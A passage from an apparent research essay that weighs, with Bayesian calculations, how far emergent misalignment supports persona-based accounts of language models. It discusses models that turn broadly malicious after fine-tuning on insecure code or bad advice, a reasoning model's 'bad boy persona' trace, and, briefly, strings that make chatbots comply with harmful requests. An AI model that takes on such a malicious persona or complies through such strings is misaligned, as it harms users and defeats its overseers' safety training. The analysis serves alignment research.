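Someone who has known about emergent misalignment for a year may feel that a persona account made it almost inevitable, and give it a likelihood of 0.90 under that account instead of 0.40. The table shows the effect of this change and two others.

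| Judgement (illustrative numbers) | Persona likelihood | Rival likelihood | Narrow likelihood | Persona account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Hindsight about the persona account | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Equal hindsight about its rival | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| A sceptic's hindsight about narrow learning | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

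In the second row, the persona account rises to 0.66 and becomes more than twice as probable as its rival, although nobody has learned anything new about language models. The third row shows that hindsight does little harm if it affects both accounts equally. But it probably doesn't, because people have usually practised explaining the result with the account they favour. In the last row, a sceptic has decided that broad malice was never very surprising, so the result supports neither account.

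### Where the likelihood comes from

A persona account implies broad malice only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, especially about what sort of person the insecure code suggests. To find the likelihood for the account as a whole, we have to average over those assumptions:

P(result | account) = sum of P(result | account, auxiliary) × P(auxiliary | account)

The last factor is how plausible each assumption was, given the account, before anyone saw the result. The original likelihood of 0.40 could come from numbers like these:

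| What the code suggests about its author (illustrative numbers) | Plausibility beforehand | Likelihood of broad malice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious in general | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Careless but friendly | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Up to something, but polite elsewhere | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.40 |

The figure of 0.90 is a reasonable likelihood for a persona account that already includes the assumption that the code suggests general malice. But that version had a prior probability of only 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, and the result raises it to 0.42. The hindsight calculation mistakenly combined the likelihood of this specific version with the prior probability of the whole account.

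A supporter of the persona account might also have explained a friendly model as adopting the persona of a careless programmer, or a polite one as adopting that of a spy. If so, the account gives some probability to those outcomes, which leaves less for the outcome that occurred. To claim the higher likelihood, the supporter has to give up those alternative explanations before seeing the result.

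### Two ways to read 20%

Dearnaley's estimate of at most about 20% for the troll is one of the few numbers a supporter has given for such an assumption, but it could mean two different things.

The figure of about a fifth might be the share of answers that a troll gives, if the fine-tuned model is a mixture of characters. Any researcher who collects enough answers would then almost certainly see some malice, so the likelihood of seeing malice under the persona account might be 0.95. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of the persona account rises to 0.67.

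The 20% might instead be the chance of the whole effect, with an 80% chance that training turns the model into someone who behaves well outside programming rather than a troll. The likelihood of the result under the persona account is then about 0.20. The persona account's probability stays at 0.30, while its rival's rises to 0.60.

Dearnaley seems to mean a share of answers, since he describes the fine-tuned model as a lasting mixture and thinks further examples would never settle who wrote the code. But a stable mixture is hard to get from Bayes' rule, because small differences in likelihood compound over 6,000 examples. If the troll started with a 20% share and was 0.1% more likely than the other characters to write each example, his share would end at 99%.

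If fine-tuning leaves half of the old assistant in place, the troll's share of answers would be 10%. Dearnaley also argues that assistant training and the usual text-generation methods make uncommon behaviour rarer. If they squared the odds, for example, odds of one to four would become one to sixteen, or about 6%. GPT-4o's published misalignment rates after training on insecure code include 20%, 7.5% and 6%, and some combination of these assumptions would fit each one. So the first reading makes some malice very likely but doesn't predict a particular rate.

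Repeated training runs could help show which reading is right. Every model should show some malice if they all become the same mixture, but most should show none if the 20% is the chance that a model shows the whole effect. The inconsistent results from Schreiber and Goldstein's open models don't look like the same mixture in every model, although differences in ability between the models could also explain them.

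### Did the result choose the persona?

Worrall would ask whether broad malice follows from the core of the persona account or whether people used it to decide which persona the code implies. They largely did the latter. In the illustrative numbers, general malice rises from 40% of the persona account before the result to 90% afterwards. In Worrall's terms, this is only conditional confirmation.

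His test seems too strict here if it means the core gets no support. Even before anyone settled on a persona, the account made broad malice eight times as probable as narrow learning did. The account could easily have explained a friendly model too, but narrow learning would have fitted that result better. The malice therefore gives the core some support over narrow learning, though none over its rival.

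Once the insecure-code result has been used to identify the persona, other results can test the account without further adjustment. For example, Dearnaley thinks the errors in the insecure code are too selective to suggest incompetence. In medicine, he argues, many ordinary mistakes are dangerous, so bad advice could also come from an overconfident fool. Models trained on bad advice should therefore be less purely malicious than models trained on insecure code, and more often wrong about facts. OpenAI's researchers had found such a difference. Their models trained on bad advice scored 98% or more for inventing facts, and the model trained on insecure code scored much lower.

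Nobody needed this difference to choose a persona, so it passes Worrall's test. It is still weak evidence, because Dearnaley published the argument after the figures were available and because the difference has a simpler explanation. The advice contained false statements, unlike the code, and almost any theory of learning implies that a model trained on falsehoods will produce more of them.

Hitchcock and Sober's concern about adjustable parameters supports a harsher judgement. A supporter of the persona account can adjust which character the code suggests, how far training moves the model towards that character, and how much uncommon behaviour is suppressed. Akaike's formula subtracts one point for each adjustable parameter. Raising the likelihood of the result from 0.40 to 1 would add only 0.92 of a point, the natural logarithm of 1 / 0.40, so a single yes-or-no result can't offset the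 penalty for even one extra parameter. The formula is only a rough guide here, because its justification assumes a good deal of data. The parameters would be worth including if one set of values fitted many experiments, but nobody has yet proposed such a set.

### How severe was the test?

Mayo's test measures how easily the persona account would have passed if it were false. In the illustrative numbers, the other two accounts together gave broad malice a probability of 0.20, so a false persona account would have had a one in five chance of passing. That makes the test moderately severe, though well short of the one in twenty that researchers usually require of a statistical test. It was hardly a test for someone who would have counted a careless programmer or a spy as an equally good success.

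Dearnaley measures the evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. He thinks the original experiment provides a moderate number of bits for the simulator account. With the illustrative likelihoods, the result favors the account by three bits over narrow learning, one bit over both alternatives combined, and none over the rival. The number of bits therefore means little until we know which alternative the account is compared with. Dearnaley acknowledges this difficulty when he discusses the later experiments, saying he finds it hard to judge what other people would have expected.

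Dearnaley is more confident about a piece of evidence from OpenAI. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to produce insecure code. When they asked it about gender roles, it wrote that it should answer in a "bad boy persona". He considers this alone worth at least ten bits of evidence, or about a thousand to one.

For that to be right, the best rival account would have to make such a remark a thousand times less probable than the persona account does. But the researchers chose which example to print. If one reasoning trace in 50 mentioned a character of this sort under the rival account, and the researchers read 200 traces, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one, and the example would hardly favour the persona account. The model had also described its answers as a role before the harmful training,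 when its reasoning on the same question mentioned responding as ChatGPT. Comparing how often such remarks occur before and after training would give much better evidence than the most striking remark does.

### Whose confidence counts?

White treats a theory's success as evidence that the theorist's aim is good, provided she did not design the theory to fit the result. Janus and Andreas plainly did not design theirs to fit emergent misalignment. But their theory also doesn't imply it, since the core leaves open who would write insecure code, so the success is only weak evidence that their aim is good. The people who added the assumption about malice already knew the result, so the success is no evidence about their aim, and we have to judge it by their record on other results. That record is short. One version of the Waluigi effect did badly when base models became misaligned, and nobody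 has yet tested the forecast about models that deny having a system prompt.

Barnes would look for people who publicly endorsed the theory without relying on the result. Several people, including Dearnaley, had endorsed the core of the theory before February 2025. Marks and colleagues write that they have found the persona selection model useful "over the past few years", which suggests that some of their confidence predates the experiment. But they published the model afterwards, and one of them credited emergent misalignment with moving them towards it. Barnes counts only public endorsements, so an earlier private opinion would not qualify. The earlier public endorsers don't seem to have stated how probable they thought broad malice was.

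Whether this matters to a reader depends on where she gets her likelihoods. In Mortera and Thompson's murder case, the defendant's probability of guilt is 36% if he blamed a Samoan before learning of the DNA report, and over 90% if he did so afterward. The order makes no difference to other evidence, such as the fact that he ran from the park.

The measured misalignment rates count equally as evidence no matter when someone proposed the persona account. But since the results were published in February 2025, the account's supporters have had a reason to say that it made malice 90% likely, whether or not that is true. A reader who relies on a supporter's assurance therefore needs to know when the supporter first gave it, unless she can work out the likelihood herself.

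### Evidence from people who weren't looking for it

Dearnaley argues that emergent misalignment is stronger evidence for the simulator account because Evans's team was not looking for support for it. He regards the team's experiments as a fairly unbiased sample of surprising behaviour in language models, and is impressed that they keep supporting the account.

He is right that this rules out one kind of selection, since nobody seems to have chosen insecure code to suit the account. It also reassures us that the data weren't manipulated to fit the account, which Dellsén sees as an advantage of accommodation, but that matters little here.

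With the first set of illustrative numbers, the persona account has a probability of 0.46 if the broad effect is real and 0.24 if it is absent. A reader who is 98% sure of the data should give the account a probability of 0.457, and one who is only 90% sure should give it 0.440. After several replications, few readers should need even this small correction.

The data on emergent misalignment are much less doubtful than the reliability of the theorists' method. A prediction made before the result was known would therefore have been worth more than the reassurance that nobody was looking for it.

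The larger problem is that even undirected experiments can give a biased sample. By Dearnaley's own description, the team ran many experiments, noticed some odd results and investigated those. Researchers are also more likely to publish a surprise than an uneventful fine-tuning run. If a persona account led us to expect broad changes in some of those uneventful runs, its failures would be missing from the literature.

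Suppose researchers try 20 kinds of narrow training, and three of them cause broad changes. The persona account gives each kind a 40% chance of doing so, and narrow learning gives each a 5% chance. If the researchers publish only those three results, readers will think that the evidence favours the persona account by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to one. But each of the other 17 results favours narrow learning by 0.95 to 0.60, and all 20 together favour it by almost five to one. These numbers are invented too, and nobody outside the teams knows how many runs caused no broad changes.

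Dearnaley also selected the papers he discusses. He picked four from the larger output of Evans's teams because he thought them relevant to the simulator account, then added four from groups connected to the large AI companies. Papers chosen for their relevance to a theory can't show how often an unbiased sample would support it.

But he does not treat all of them as strong support. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and other cities, and the model identified the city as Paris. Dearnaley says almost any view of language models would lead us to expect this, so it provides little evidence either way. He also thinks the article with the bird names and the Terminator reads like a fairly systematic attempt to test simple consequences of the simulator account, whether or not its authors would use that name. If so, it does not belong in a sample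 of undirected discoveries.

### Three claims of different strength

So far, "the persona account" has meant the general claim that training can change a model's character and so affect unrelated behaviour. Supporters also make a more specific claim about how this happens, and some think personas explain nearly everything a chatbot does. Emergent misalignment doesn't support these three claims equally.

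| Claim | What emergent misalignment adds | What would be more informative |
|---|---|---|
| Training shifts the model's character | Some support against narrow learning | Results that rivals don't expect, such as a particular kind of character |
| Fine-tuning works by conditioning on evidence about the character | Little, since other mechanisms could cause the same shift | The same evidence presented through different training methods |
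| Personas explain nearly all behaviour | Very little | A search for behaviour that no persona explains |

The general claim has also passed a test in the opposite direction. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained to be helpful but not to be safe. They fine-tuned it on safe answers about just two subjects, harassment and illegal activity. The model became safer in general, including on subjects they had filtered out of the training data. They also varied the ethical outlook of the examples. A model trained on consequentialist examples, in which an action's results decide whether it is right, later agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about duties.

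This result was published four months after the persona selection model, so it could not have been used in developing that model. The efficiency account would also lead us to expect the general improvement in safety. The match between the examples and the later beliefs is more specific, and a persona account implies it. The evidence would be even stronger if the tested beliefs were unlike anything in the examples, since a model can also learn an ethical outlook directly from text that expresses it.

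Marks and colleagues doubt the strict version of the specific claim, in which fine-tuning only conditions the model on evidence. The appendix of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that gives another reason for doubt. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank training restricts the changes to a few directions in each table of parameters, while full fine-tuning has no such restriction. Low-rank training moved the model's activity towards a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

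If the examples are evidence about a character, they should suggest the same character however many parameters the training can change. Suppose that half of the persona account's probability belongs to versions with strict conditioning and half to versions without it. If a difference between training methods has probability 0.10 with strict conditioning and 0.50 without it, observing that difference lowers the strict versions' share from 50% to 17%. The persona account's general claim loses much less probability, because a change of character could have another mechanism.

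Another result from Drake and Eberstadt is hard for any simple account to explain. When they pushed a model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it. They think the training overcompensated for the push. That may be correct, but a supporter of persona accounts could have explained a fall in misalignment even more easily.

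Emergent misalignment gives the least support to the claim that personas explain nearly all behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model does not imply that the new persona fully explains a misaligned model's behaviour. If Costa and Vicente are right about collapse, persona selection is only part of what happens even in emergent misalignment.

Most of the evidence Marks and colleagues discuss on this point does not involve insecure code. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This suggests that the model has no persistent aims of its own outside conversations. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making anthrax, also without that format, it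 always changed the subject, even though the Assistant was not supposed to be speaking.

They also note that neural networks can learn to play superhuman chess from random initial weights, without human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character from the training text. They expect that much more post-training would give chatbots more opportunity to develop such behaviour, though they had not noticed their model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

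One success adds little support to this claim, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we compare the view that personas explain 95% of a chatbot's behaviour with the view that they explain 60%. A randomly chosen behaviour favours the first view by only 1.6 to one if a persona explains it, but favours the second by eight to one if no persona does, which is enough to outweigh four successes. The meaningless strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests are therefore a more important test of this claim than emergent misalignment.
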